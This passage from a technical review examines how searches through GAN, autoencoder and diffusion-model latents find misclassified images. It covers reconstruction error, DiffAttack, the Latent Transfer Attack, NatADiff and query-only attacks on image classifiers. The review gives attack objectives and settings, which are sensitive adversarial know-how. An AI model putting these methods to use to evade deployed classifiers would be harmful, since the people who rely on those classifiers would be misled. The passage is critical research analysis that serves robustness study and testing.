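| HyNeA | 0.787 | 0.750 | 2.5% | 0.28–0.35 |
| GIFTbench | 0.463 | 0.438 | 7.5% | 0.50–0.59 |
| Mimicry | 0.287 | 0.388 | 7.5% | 0.73 |

HyNeA changed the classifier's answer every time, so by the raters' judgment, roughly a fifth of its apparent errors were not errors. The three measures rank the searches in the same order, which suggests that staying close to the original helps preserve the class. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three searches, and GIFTbench's ratings come from just four images. Only 20 people gave valid answers, and their agreement was at most fair.

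The wording of the question also makes an image more likely to count as keeping its label. Raters said whether an object of the original class was present, not which label suited the image best. A picture of a teddy bear beside a pizza would count as keeping the label "teddy bear", although "pizza" would also be a reasonable answer.

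## Starting from real photographs: what the generator cannot reproduce

Many of the searches described so far started from generated images, so each starting image had an exact code. A photograph usually has none, so the search inverts it and looks for classifier errors around the resulting copy. The pixel distance between the photograph and the copy is the reconstruction error. It is at least as large as the inversion gap, and larger if the inversion missed a better code.

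### How the copy changes the reported distance

Write x for the photograph, x₀ for its copy and x′ for the misclassified image that the search returns. Let e be the reconstruction error ‖x₀ − x‖, and let a be the change that the search made, ‖x′ − x₀‖. By the triangle inequality,

|e − a| ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ e + a.

When e is much larger than a, the distance from the photograph to the error is roughly e, whatever the classifier.

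Buzhinsky and colleagues found that an autoencoder's reconstruction error can be much larger than the change needed to fool a classifier. They measured both as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on a scale from −1 to 1. Their autoencoder's copies of women's faces differed from the photographs by 0.175 on average. A search that could change pixels freely fooled their ordinary face classifiers with a mean change of 0.0028, about a sixtieth of that.

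If a search through the codes changes the copy by 0.01, the result is between 0.165 and 0.185 from the photograph. Unrelated directions in a space of 49,152 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so if the change is unrelated to the reconstruction error, the distance is about 0.1753. For a classifier that requires twice the change, it is about 0.1761, only 0.5% more. Measuring from the copy would show the factor of two, but the distance would then describe the copy instead of the photograph.

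Pixel limits have the same problem. A common limit lets each value change by 8/255 of its range, which is 0.063 on this scale. A copy with an error of 0.175 exceeds that limit before the search starts. Unless a much better code existed, the search would find no mislabeled images within the limit, and its failure would not be evidence about the classifier.

### Reconstruction followed by gradient search

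The class-specific generators of Buzhinsky and colleagues were autoencoders with codes of 511 numbers for faces (female or male) and scenes (bedroom or church), all at 128 by 128 pixels, and GANs with codes of 64 numbers for MNIST digits. Code distances are scaled so that a typical code has length 1. The search has four steps:

1. Find a code for the photograph, using the generator for its true class.
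2. Shrink the code towards zero, by either 10.6% or 29.3%.
3. Follow the gradient that lowers the true label's score relative to the best other score, keeping the code within a set L2 distance of the shrunken code. Stop when the label changes.
4. To look for the smallest change, start with a generous limit of 2.5 and small steps. If the search restarts, use the shortest distance found so far as the new limit.

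Shrinking the code compensates for the search, which tends to make codes longer than those used to train the generator. The reported distance is measured from the shrunken code, so it leaves this step out. On faces, shrinking by 29.3% moves the code by 0.293, over three times the reported distance, which averaged 0.088 for the ordinary classifiers. But Buzhinsky and colleagues found that the shrunken copies still looked close to the originals.

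They define eight measures, of which three matter most for photographs:

- **Latent reconstruction accuracy** is the share of photographs whose copies the classifier labels correctly.
- **Latent adversarial reconstruction severity** is the mean size of the smallest code change that gives a wrong label.
- **Latent adversarial reconstruction accuracy** is the share of photographs for which no code change up to a chosen limit gives a wrong label.

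Similar measures use random codes instead of photographs as starting points. The table gives their averages over three classifiers of each kind, with the codes shrunk by 10.6%. The "augmented" classifiers were also trained on shifted, recoloured and partly erased images.

| Data | Training | Accuracy, photographs | Accuracy, copies | Mean pixel change | Mean code change | Withstood code changes up to 0.1 |
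|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Cut short | 94.3% | 95.1% | 0.0023 | 0.070 | 22.0% |
| Faces | Ordinary | 97.6% | 98.4% | 0.0028 | 0.095 | 33.8% |
| Faces | Augmented | 96.3% | 97.4% | 0.0029 | 0.090 | 30.4% |
| Faces | Noisy images | 96.2% | 96.2% | 0.0118 | 0.088 | 26.6% |
| Faces | Augmented and noisy | 94.8% | 94.7% | 0.0128 | 0.082 | 24.2% |
| Scenes | Cut short | 93.9% | 92.0% | 0.0017 | 0.065 | 31.7% |
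| Scenes | Ordinary | 98.4% | 96.6% | 0.0023 | 0.098 | 44.4% |
| Scenes | Augmented | 97.4% | 96.6% | 0.0036 | 0.099 | 41.5% |
| Scenes | Noisy images | 92.8% | 89.9% | 0.0140 | 0.103 | 37.6% |
| Scenes | Augmented and noisy | 93.6% | 92.1% | 0.0149 | 0.094 | 32.2% |

The ordinary face classifiers did slightly better on the copies than on the photographs, so a large reconstruction error doesn't necessarily confuse a classifier. But the true label may have helped, because an autoencoder trained only on women's faces could make a copy look more typically female than the photograph did.

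The link between accuracy and code distance is clearest on faces, where the mean code change follows accuracy exactly. The link is weaker on scenes because the noise-trained classifiers have the lowest accuracy but the largest mean code change.

In 2020, Buzhinsky and colleagues reported no such link between code distance and ordinary pixel robustness. In the journal version, they tested three times as many classifiers and called the evidence inconclusive. Pixel robustness had a small positive correlation with the mean code change but a negative correlation with the share of images for which the search found no mislabeled image.

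The theorem about concentric spheres offers one explanation for the link with accuracy. The autoencoders' codes are meant to lie on a sphere in 511 dimensions. If a share μ of that sphere produces mislabelled images, the mean distance to the nearest such code is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√511. Using the error rates on copies for μ gives 0.073 for the face classifiers whose training was cut short and 0.095 for the ordinary ones, while the search found 0.070 and 0.095. On faces, the code distance may therefore add little to what accuracy already shows. The formula works less well for the noise-trained scene classifiers, giving 0.056 when the search found 0.103. It assumes that photographs' codes cover the sphere evenly and that the search starts on the sphere, and neither is strictly true.

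Buzhinsky and colleagues suggest a related explanation, which they call speculative, based on the link that Ford and colleagues found between errors in noise and nearby errors.

A smaller test on ImageNet used BigGAN and five existing classifiers. Making the one robust classifier mislabel an image took pixel changes about 14 times as large as for the next best classifier, but code changes only 4% larger. The test started from generated images because inverting photographs would have taken too long.

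### The same search as a software test

Software engineers use similar searches to find weaknesses in a classifier before release. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, introduced the tool whose altered house numbers mostly lost their original digit in the study by Riccio and Tonella. It encodes a test image x with a variational autoencoder, then runs a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates a population of codes and keeps those with the lowest value of a fitness function:

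- The fitness is infinite if the classifier gives the new image x′ the same label as x.
- Otherwise, it is ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, where E is the encoder.

The reconstruction error in pixels doesn't enter this distance, because both images pass through the encoder. The algorithm can't use infinite values to choose a search direction, so the first population must already include some images whose labels have changed. Kang and colleagues create this population by adding normally distributed noise to the original's code, which has 400 numbers for MNIST. The noise typically moves the code a distance of 20, as far as a random code is from zero, so the search starts far from the original and works back toward it. They do not state the population size or the number of generations, so the query budget is unknown.

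To check that the results lay near the classifier's boundary, Kang and colleagues switched off random parts of the network and measured how much its probabilities varied. The variation was 0.75 for 10,000 generated digits and 0.14 for ordinary test digits. One of the generated digits could be either a 4 or a 9. They wanted ambiguous images for testing boundaries, but an image with no clear label is poor evidence that the classifier made an error.

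Two of their other uses of the search depend less on the true label. In one, they searched for images on which two classifiers disagree. If such an image has a single clear label, at least one classifier must be wrong. In the other, they deliberately mixed up the labels 0 and 1 in the training data, and the share of searches that turned one label into the other rose well before the error rate on ordinary test images did.

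Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, tested traffic-sign classifiers at the Technical University of Munich. Their autoencoder generates an image from one of 43 sign classes and a code of 16 numbers. The search starts from a random code instead of a photograph, so it has no reconstruction error. It then adjusts the code to maximise the classifier's loss, taking 20 steps of 0.05 and changing each number by at most 0.5 in total.

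The number of steps can act as a hidden distance limit. With ten steps, no number can change by more than 0.5, so raising the limit from 0.5 to 1 left the failure rate at 67%. With 40 steps, the same increase raised the failure rate from 78% to 97%.

| Classifier | Failures, random codes | Failures, after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, standard network | 7.8% | 75.9% |
| Traffic signs, more accurate network | 1.7% | 44.2% |
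| MNIST, standard network | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| MNIST, SpinalNet | 0.3% | 23.9% |

Generating 86,000 images took about seven minutes. For the standard network, the failure rate ranged from 2.6% for "no entry" signs to 99.9% for "bicycles crossing". The requested class served as the true label and no one checked the images, so the generator may have caused some of the failures.

Speth and colleagues obtained better evidence by planting a fault. They trained a classifier on a set in which 10% of the images, all bright around the edges, had wrong labels. They then grouped the codes of "no passing" signs that this classifier got wrong. The search found the planted fault, as one group of 385 codes lay 0.41 from the average code of bright-edged images, while every group for the unaltered classifier was more than 1.09 away.

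They chose brightness partly because the autoencoder could represent it, and they acknowledge that the method cannot find faults the autoencoder cannot represent. On CIFAR-100, the autoencoder's copies were so blurred that they did not test a classifier.

### Photographs that lie outside the range

Generators that produce better-looking images do not necessarily avoid this problem. In *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, Friedman and Weiss inverted training images with several recent GANs. For each image, they generated about 500 samples, started from the code of the closest one, and ran 500 to 750 steps of gradient descent. They repeated this about four times and kept the best copy.

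The procedure recovered generated images almost exactly, so it worked when an exact code existed. Given photographs of birds, it returned realistic pictures of different birds. A search for errors would then explore images near the generated bird instead of the photographed one.

They also used a GAN trained only on blue herons to invert images of other things. It reproduced sports cars about as accurately as herons, mostly by copying the background and leaving out the car. It reproduced some photographs of house numbers more accurately than herons. A small reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an image belongs to the training data.

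A probability score doesn't reliably solve this problem. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) adds a term to the search objective that favours images to which a variational autoencoder assigns high probability. But Friedman and Weiss found that the heron GAN assigned a higher probability density to house numbers than to unseen herons, and they cite earlier work that found similar failures in other kinds of generator.

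Their inversions changed only StyleGAN's input code, but networks of this family also have larger internal codes. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2022) describes a version of StyleGAN2 with 512 numbers in its input code and 9,088 in its internal "style" code. Le Coz and colleagues searched the style codes of a smaller version for changes that make a digit classifier mislabel the image. They avoided inversion by starting from an average digit of each class.

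### Codes for images of something else

Longer codes let a generator copy images more closely, but they also let it produce images unrelated to its training data. *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi, 2019) searched GANs trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, for codes that would produce faces, shoes and handwritten characters. The search minimised the pixel error plus a penalty that kept the code's mean, variance and higher moments close to those of an ordinary random code.

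The search succeeded. Nearly every code passed a statistical test for ordinary codes, so checking a code's length or distribution cannot guarantee that its image shows anything from the training data. Increasing the code from 100 to 512 numbers reduced the root-mean-square error from about 0.10 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the unwanted images became clearer.

Even with generators that take a class as input, Pasquini and colleagues could produce every target image under every class. A search that uses the requested class as the true label could therefore report an error on an image that shows something else.

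However, they were looking for such images, and a search for classifier errors might rarely reach them. Generators trained on coloured MNIST digits could not reproduce the targets, and neither could certain GANs with a different network design, even though these GANs were trained on CIFAR-10.

### One connected surface, several classes

Images between classes are harder to avoid. A generator is normally continuous, so moving smoothly from the code of a 0 to the code of a 1 changes the image smoothly. If real 0s and 1s form separate groups, some images along the way must belong to neither.

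Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) prove a version of this for probability densities in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*. If the codes come from a mixture of n normal distributions and the data form more than n well-separated pieces, a continuous generator's high-density region cannot have the same number of pieces as the data's. The generator therefore gives a high density to some points where the real data's density is not high.

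The theorem does not limit how thin these bridges between classes can be, so random codes may rarely land on one. A search for the nearest label change is more likely to reach one, because the classifier's boundary has to cross the bridge somewhere. This may be why such searches so often return digits that could be a 4 or a 9.

Jang and colleagues tested how this affects projection on three two-dimensional datasets, such as a pair of interlocking half-circles. They moved points 0.2 away from the data and used a generator to project them back. With an ordinary generator, the points ended up an average of 0.65 to 1.52 from where they had started. With one cluster of codes per class, the average distance fell to between 0.15 and 0.44. Part of the improvement came from starting the projection once in every class.

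Using a separate generator for each class, as Buzhinsky and colleagues do, removes the bridges between classes, but each generator can still create bridges within a class that has several distinct forms, such as 7s with and without a crossbar.

### Which conclusions survive

If people see a bedroom in a generated image and the classifier labels it "church", the classifier is wrong, even if the image poorly matches the photograph from which the search started. The evidence for the planted fault in the traffic-sign classifier is also convincing, because it does not depend on how faithfully the autoencoder copies photographs.

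Comparisons between classifiers are less reliable but still useful if all are tested with the same generator and distances are measured from its copies of the photographs. Buzhinsky and colleagues found that these distances were linked to accuracy with several kinds of generator, but they warn that an imperfect search could rank classifiers wrongly.

The measured distance from a photograph to the nearest error is the least reliable result, because the reconstruction error can be much larger than that distance and there may be much closer errors outside the generator's range. The search would miss those errors, so failing to find one is weak evidence that a classifier is safe on photographs. Claims that the errors lie on the data manifold are also doubtful when they rest on a learned generator. The results with fonts and curves are unaffected because a program defines that data exactly.

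Whether newer generators narrow the gap depends on the kind. Friedman and Weiss compared several on unseen CIFAR-10 images by log-likelihood, which is higher when a model considers real images more probable. The table also gives FID, for which lower is better:

| Generator | Type | Log-likelihood (bits per dimension) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN variant | GAN | −6.68 | 8.7 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | −7.27 | 1.88 |
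| DDPM++ | Diffusion model | −2.99 | 2.92 |

StyleGAN-XL, the newer GAN, has a much better FID but a worse log-likelihood. The diffusion model has a far better log-likelihood, though this is only indirect evidence of how accurately it would reproduce a photograph.

Reversible generators, which Jang and colleagues used, can eliminate the reconstruction error because every image has its own code, with as many numbers as the image itself. But even images of pure noise have codes, so limiting the search to images the generator can produce no longer restricts it. The search needs another way to keep its images realistic, such as a limit on how far the code may move.

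## Diffusion models: changing an inverted image by gradient

Diffusion models are nearly reversible generators, because with a suitable sampling rule almost every photograph has its own starting noise. Attacks based on them differ mostly in how they keep their results realistic.

### From noise to image and back

To train a diffusion model, a program takes an image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

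xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε.

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases, so xₜ ranges from an almost clean image to almost pure noise. A network learns to predict ε from xₜ. Generation starts with pure noise and removes it in stages. Under the DDIM sampling rule, each stage works as follows:

1. Run the network on xₜ to get a prediction ε̂ of its noise.
2. Estimate the clean image: x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ.
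3. Mix this estimate with the same predicted noise at the next lower noise level: xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · ε̂.

Early estimates of the clean image are poor, so each stage moves the noisy image only part of the way towards the current estimate. An older rule, DDPM, adds fresh random noise at every stage, so the same starting noise can lead to many images. DDIM adds none, so the starting noise determines the image and can serve as its latent code.

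DDIM inversion finds this code for a photograph by running the rule in reverse, from x₀ towards noise. Reversing a stage exactly would require the noise prediction for xₜ₊₁, which is not yet known, so the inversion uses the prediction for xₜ instead. *DIA* (2025), a paper on images that disrupt inversion, points out that this assumes the prediction barely changes between neighbouring stages.

A one-pixel image illustrates the error this assumption introduces. If pixel values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best possible noise prediction is √(1 − aₜ) · xₜ. When a pixel with value 1 is inverted to the level where aₜ = 0.5 and then denoised, it comes back as 0.50 with one large stage in each direction, 0.94 with ten well-spaced stages, and 0.99 with a hundred. For real photographs, *SCA* (2024) notes that accurate inversion can take about 1,000 stages.

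Stable Diffusion adds another source of error because it runs diffusion on the codes of an autoencoder, whose decoder then produces the pixels. Even a perfect inversion of the diffusion process therefore returns only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the photograph.

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys 18 diffusion-based attacks on image classifiers, face recognition and object detectors, and sorts them into four families. One family inverts a photograph and changes the result, another steers the model with a classifier's gradient during generation, a third makes patches that fool object detectors, and the fourth breaks defences that use diffusion models to clean images. The survey describes DiffAttack, from the inversion family, as the first attack to use a diffusion model to make adversarial examples.

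### DiffAttack

In *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed DiffAttack to fool classifiers that the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker follows the gradient of one available classifier, the surrogate, and hopes the resulting image will also fool others.

DiffAttack divides Stable Diffusion's process into 20 stages and inverts the photograph through only five of them. The search then changes the resulting partly noisy latent xₜ, and five stages of denoising turn it back into an image. Generation settles an image's layout before its details, so a shallow inversion leaves most of the layout fixed. Inverting ten stages instead of five worsened the FID from 66.7 to 97.9.

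The model also receives a caption, the name of the photograph's class. At each stage of denoising, it predicts the noise with and without the caption and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Inversion leaves this guidance out, so using it in denoising would make the copy differ from the photograph. DiffAttack therefore first adjusts the input that stands for "no caption" to improve the reconstruction.

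The search then minimises

−10 · loss(h(x′), y) + 10,000 · V + 100 · ‖S − S₀‖² over xₜ,

where x′ is the denoised image and y its class. The first term rewards a high classification loss. The other two use attention maps, which record how strongly the parts of the model's input influence one another.

V measures how unevenly attention to the class name is spread across the image. If four regions have attention values of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, V is 0.12, and if all four have 0.3, V is zero. Minimising V evens out the attention so that the diffusion model no longer links the class name to the object. Chen and colleagues treat the diffusion model as a second classifier to fool. Minimising V does not help preserve the image's layout.

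The last term does preserve it. S is the self-attention map, which records how the parts of the image relate to each other, and S₀ is the same map for an unaltered copy of the latent. Keeping S similar to S₀ means that regions that belonged together in the photograph still do after the attack.

The search is limited to 30 updates but has no limit on pixel changes. It uses AdamW, a variant of Adam, with a learning rate of 0.01, so each number in the latent can move by roughly 0.3 in total, which loosely limits the distance. When Chen and colleagues tried to force a particular wrong label, the search succeeded on 61.4% of images. Raising the learning rate tenfold increased this to 99.8%, but FID also rose from 74.7 to 147.2, so the higher success rate came with much more distortion.

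On 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, DiffAttack reduced the accuracy of its surrogate classifier, ResNet-50, from 92.7% to 3.7%. The average accuracy of ten other classifiers fell from about 89% to 39.2%. The best of five pixel attacks reduced that average to 40.9%, but with a worse FID (79.8, against 62.6 for DiffAttack).

Most of DiffAttack's advantage comes from working through the diffusion model, and little comes from V. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the other classifiers were still 74.5% accurate after an attack that changed pixels directly. Changing the latent instead, without V, lowered their accuracy to 66.5%, and adding V lowered it only slightly further, to 65.4%.

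The pixel attack did better on the surrogate itself, Inception-v3, reducing its accuracy to 0%, while the complete DiffAttack reduced it to 13.9%. Most of the photographs on which DiffAttack failed must therefore have had mislabeled images nearby that its search did not find or that the decoder could not produce.

DiffAttack's images are perceptually close to the original photographs. Their mean LPIPS distance from the photographs was between 0.126 and 0.154 for nine surrogates, lower than that of the other attacks in the comparison in all but one case. The objective doesn't limit pixel distance, and the attack doesn't search for the smallest change that produces an error.

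The self-attention term and the shallow inversion help keep the images close to the photographs. Without its structural controls, DiffAttack fooled more classifiers, but FID rose from 63.9 to 96.2. *SCA* reports that ACA, another attack that changes Stable Diffusion's latents, greatly alters the meaning of images. SCA's own method uses the original image's meaning to guide the whole attack.

### Why the gradients are expensive

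A gradient has to pass backwards through every denoising stage to reach xₜ, as it does through the 200 steps of Defense-GAN's loop. Each denoising stage runs a large network in full, so the computer must either store the network's intermediate values for every run or recalculate them.

With five stages and 30 updates, DiffAttack must run the network at least 150 times forwards and 150 times backwards, and guidance roughly doubles both numbers. For one small image, it used 14 gigabytes of memory and took 29.9 seconds, compared with about 0.3 gigabytes and 0.2 seconds for simple pixel attacks. A search through 1,000 stages would need 200 times as many runs.

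Stopping the inversion early is the simplest way to reduce the computing resources needed. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe another shortcut, used by a different method also called DiffAttack, which targets diffusion-based defences. This method passes the gradient back through the chain in segments, which limits the memory needed at any one time.

A search can also give the classifier the estimate x̂₀ from the current stage instead of the finished image, as NatADiff does. The gradient then passes through the diffusion network only once, but x̂₀ is usually a worse picture than the remaining stages would produce. The Latent Transfer Attack avoids the problem by leaving out the denoising.

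### The Latent Transfer Attack

The Latent Transfer Attack, published in March 2026, changes the code that Stable Diffusion's autoencoder gives a photograph, without using noise, a caption or attention maps. Writing x for the photograph, z for the code, D for the decoder, n for the number of pixel values and T for a random resizing and cropping of the image, the search minimises

−average over T of loss(h(T(D(z))), y) + 10 · (1/n) · Σᵢ max(|D(z)ᵢ − xᵢ| − 16/255, 0).

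The first term rewards a high loss, averaged over four random versions of the image at each step, so that the attack still works after classifiers resize and crop their inputs. The second term is a penalty, with a fixed multiplier of 10, that is zero while every pixel value stays within 16/255 of its value in the photograph. The search runs Adam for 150 steps and blurs the accumulated change in the code every tenth step to remove artefacts.

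The penalty is weak. It would be only 0.5 if every pixel value exceeded the limit by 0.05, while lowering the true label's probability from 99% to 1% raises the loss by 4.6.

The image quality scores in *Latent Transfer Attack* also imply that many images exceeded the 16/255 limit, assuming that the scores use the same resolution as the penalty. The scores are given as PSNR, which expresses the root-mean-square pixel change in decibels and is higher when two images are closer. An image that kept strictly within the limit would score at least 24.05, but the averages for the three surrogates were 22.26, 21.99 and 18.75. Changing the limit to anything from 4/255 to 32/255 also had almost no effect on the success rate.

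The table compares the attack with DiffAttack and P2FA, a recent pixel attack. All three use ResNet-50 as the surrogate. "Fooled" is the share of images that a network misclassifies, averaged over nine networks including the surrogate. The pixel changes, calculated from PSNR, are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Fooled | PSNR | Pixel change | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding only | 10.2% | 25.98 | 0.050 | 0.84 | 0.118 | 34.6 |
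| P2FA | 83.4% | 26.92 | 0.045 | 0.76 | 0.232 | 121.1 |
| DiffAttack | 51.1% | 23.31 | 0.068 | 0.76 | 0.124 | 49.0 |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 89.9% | 22.26 | 0.077 | 0.74 | 0.235 | 96.9 |

P2FA's images are the closest to the photographs in pixel distance, but DiffAttack's are much closer by LPIPS. The Latent Transfer Attack's images are the farthest by both measures, though only slightly farther than P2FA's by LPIPS. In pixel distance, they are at best loosely close to the photographs.

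Eight people looked at images one at a time and judged whether each was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of untouched photographs to be original, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's images and 19.0% of the Latent Transfer Attack's. The study measured realism and did not test whether the modified images kept their true labels.

The first row of the table gives the reconstruction error. Encoding and decoding alone change a photograph by 0.050, equivalent to about 42% of the Latent Transfer Attack's mean squared change and 54% of DiffAttack's. The reconstructed copy, without any attack, is almost as far from the photograph by LPIPS as DiffAttack's image is. The comparison is rough because DiffAttack may have used a different resolution or version of the autoencoder.

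The Latent Transfer Attack is strongest at fooling networks whose design differs from the surrogate's. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, it fooled the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on 71.3% of images, compared with 49.5% for the best competing attack. *Latent Transfer Attack* attributes this to the decoder, which turns changes in the code into smooth, broad changes in the picture instead of fine noise. Different networks may share more weaknesses to smooth changes than to noise.

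Part of the advantage may come from larger changes to the images. The highest success rate, 98.4%, came with VGG-16 as surrogate, which also had the largest mean pixel change, about 0.116. Stronger blurring of the code made the images look better but lowered the success rate with ResNet-50 from 97.8% to 82.3%. Taking more steps raised the success rate but made the images look worse. The search doesn't stop at the first error, so its images are farther from the originals than they need to be to fool the surrogate.

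Without the denoising, the Latent Transfer Attack still took 38.1 seconds per image, compared with 68.4 for DiffAttack on the same hardware. It remains slow because each of its 150 steps runs the decoder once and the classifier four times.

### NatADiff and guided generation

DiffAttack and the Latent Transfer Attack both edit a given photograph. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) contrasts this with attacks that start from random noise and make a new image of the same concept. One such attack, AdvDiff (2024), moves the noisy image at every stage of generation in the direction that raises the classifier's probability for a chosen wrong label.

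Collins, French and colleagues (2025) found in *NatADiff* that this guidance hardly changes the picture. Images generated from the same noise with and without guidance are nearly identical, much like a photograph before and after a pixel attack. The guided image is therefore close to an image the model would have made without guidance, though not to any photograph.

NatADiff aims for visible changes. Collins and colleagues observed that classifiers often go wrong when a picture contains features associated with another class, as when a school bus beside snowbanks gets the label "snowplow". Their method steers generation towards images that combine both classes. At each stage it replaces the noise prediction with

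ε₀ + (1 − μ) · ω · v₁ + μ · ρ · v₂ − s · β · g.

Here ε₀ is the prediction without a caption. Adding v₁ to it gives the prediction for a caption naming the true class, and adding v₂ instead gives the one for a caption naming both classes. The vector g is the classifier's gradient towards the wrong label, scaled to length 1, and β is the current noise level. The remaining letters set the strength of each influence. Collins and colleagues set μ to 0.2, so most of the caption guidance still points towards the true class.

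NatADiff gives the classifier several transformed versions of the estimate x̂₀, which weakens the part of the gradient that would add only faint noise. It generates each image in 200 DDIM steps. At some steps, it adds noise back and repeats the denoising to repair damage done by the guidance. Generating one image takes about 103 seconds.

Collins and colleagues compared the methods using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The average again covers nine networks, including the surrogate. The last column gives the FID between each method's images and ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers often get wrong.

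| Method | Starts from | Surrogate fooled | Average fooled | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | photograph | 92.5% | 47.2% | 76.8 |
| ACA | photograph | 78.8% | 52.9% | 77.9 |
| AdvDiff-style guidance, random wrong label | noise | 99.6% | 39.0% | 92.4 |
| NatADiff, random wrong label | noise | 96.9% | 56.8% | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar wrong label | noise | 99.3% | 68.2% | 95.9 |

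NatADiff fools other networks most often, but the figures may exaggerate its success. The same networks mislabelled 5.7% of ordinary photographs on average, but this is the wrong baseline for generated images because Stable Diffusion may draw the wrong thing without any attack. For example, the caption "crane" could produce a bird or a machine, and ImageNet has a class for each.

The results for AdvDiff-style guidance suggest that this happens often. With a large vision transformer as surrogate and random wrong labels, the guidance fooled each of the other eight networks on between 32% and 36% of images. Pixel attacks on the same surrogate fooled them on only about 4% to 11%. Since the guidance barely changes the picture, many of its apparent successes may be images that these networks would have mislabelled anyway.

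Evidence that NatADiff's images resemble naturally occurring errors is mixed. When the wrong label is chosen at random, its images are much closer to ImageNet-A than those made with AdvDiff-style guidance. They are slightly farther away when the wrong label is similar to the true one, although these images fool more networks. Collins and colleagues attribute the good scores of attacks that edit photographs to the photographs themselves, but in their table the unedited photographs score 94.7.

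NatADiff has no original image to compare its output with, so pixel distance and LPIPS can't be computed. At most, it can guarantee that the output shows the requested class, and raising the setting μ makes that less certain. Raising μ from 0 to 0.5 increased the average success rate from 52.1% to 69.5%, but at high values, some images showed both classes and others showed only the wrong one, which meant the classifier had labeled them correctly. Collins and colleagues chose 0.2 because they saw neither problem in the images they inspected at that setting.

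They then showed 22 people 60 images each and asked whether the true class, the wrong class or neither was present. People saw the true class 91% of the time, the wrong class 7% and neither 2%. This is good evidence for the 148 easily recognised classes in the study, but weaker evidence for wrong labels that are similar to the true one in general, because these can be closely related dog breeds that untrained people can't tell apart.

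## Searches that see only the classifier's answers

DiffAttack and similar searches need a surrogate classifier's gradient. Other searches submit images to the target classifier and use only its answers. Score-based searches use the probability of each label, while label-only searches use just the top label. Zhao and colleagues' label-only search sampled randomly around an image's code and could use 805,000 queries on a single digit. The searches of 2026 need a few hundred to a few thousand queries, mainly because they use the answers to choose which direction to move.

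### Estimating a gradient from queries

A search can measure a slope without seeing inside the classifier. It moves the code z a little way in a random direction u, then the same distance the other way, and compares the two scores. The method known as NES (natural evolution strategies) averages q such measurements. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, write the estimate as

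(1/q) · Σₖ [S(z + ηuₖ) − S(z − ηuₖ)] / (2η) · uₖ,

where S is the logarithm of a wrong label's probability and η is a small step.

Suppose the code has two numbers, the score is −2, and the true gradient is (3, 1), which the search doesn't know. With η = 0.1, four queries give:

| Direction u | Score at z + 0.1u | Score at z − 0.1u | Slope | Slope × u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1.6 | −2.4 | 4 | (4, 4) |
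| (1, −1) | −1.8 | −2.2 | 2 | (2, −2) |

The average of the last column is (3, 1), exactly the gradient, because the two directions happen to be perpendicular and of a convenient length. If the second direction had been (1, 0), the average would have been (3.5, 2), which is 11 degrees off but still points uphill.

When the classifier returns only labels, each query gives +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. Near most codes, every query gives the same answer, so the search must first find a point on the classifier's boundary. There, a step in either of the table's two directions would give +1, and averaging the directions would give (1, 0), which is 18 degrees from the true gradient.

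The estimate gets less accurate as the code gets longer. For q random directions and a code of d numbers, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(q/(q + d)). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and Stable Diffusion's code for it has 3,136. Fifteen directions take 30 queries and give a cosine of about 0.01 for the image and 0.07 for the code. Reaching 0.07 by changing pixels would take about 1,440 queries.

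A short code therefore reduces the number of queries needed to find a direction that lowers the loss. But it also removes most of the directions in which the nearest error might lie, so the advantage may not last as more queries are allowed.

### Latent Geometric Chords

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, published in May, describe a label-only search that starts from a real photograph x. An autoencoder turns the photograph into a code z₀ and the search changes this to z, but the classifier never sees the decoded image G(z). It sees

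x + G(z) − G(z₀),

with any pixel value outside the permitted range moved back to its limit. Take a pixel whose value is 0.50 in the photograph, 0.44 in the autoencoder's copy and 0.47 after the search has changed the code. An ordinary search would return 0.47, which is darker than the photograph even though the search brightened the pixel. Khine and colleagues add the difference of 0.03 to the original and return 0.53. If the code hasn't moved, the result is the photograph itself, so the reconstruction error has gone.

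The drawback is that the generator usually cannot make the resulting image. The difference between two plausible images may not look plausible when added to a third, especially where the copy has blurred or shifted an edge.

Khine and colleagues also argue that the method widens the search. They call the difference between two generated images a chord. Specifying a chord takes two codes, or 2k numbers if each code has k. For a generator whose images change at a bounded rate as the code changes, they prove that the set of all chords has at most 2k dimensions, compared with at most k for the set of generated images.

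This is weaker than it sounds. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that the set of chords is larger. More importantly, the algorithm fixes z₀ for each photograph and changes only z. It therefore searches a copy of the generator's range, shifted to pass through the photograph. This copy still has at most k dimensions, so the shift is a more likely reason for the good results than the extra dimensions.

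The search proceeds as follows:

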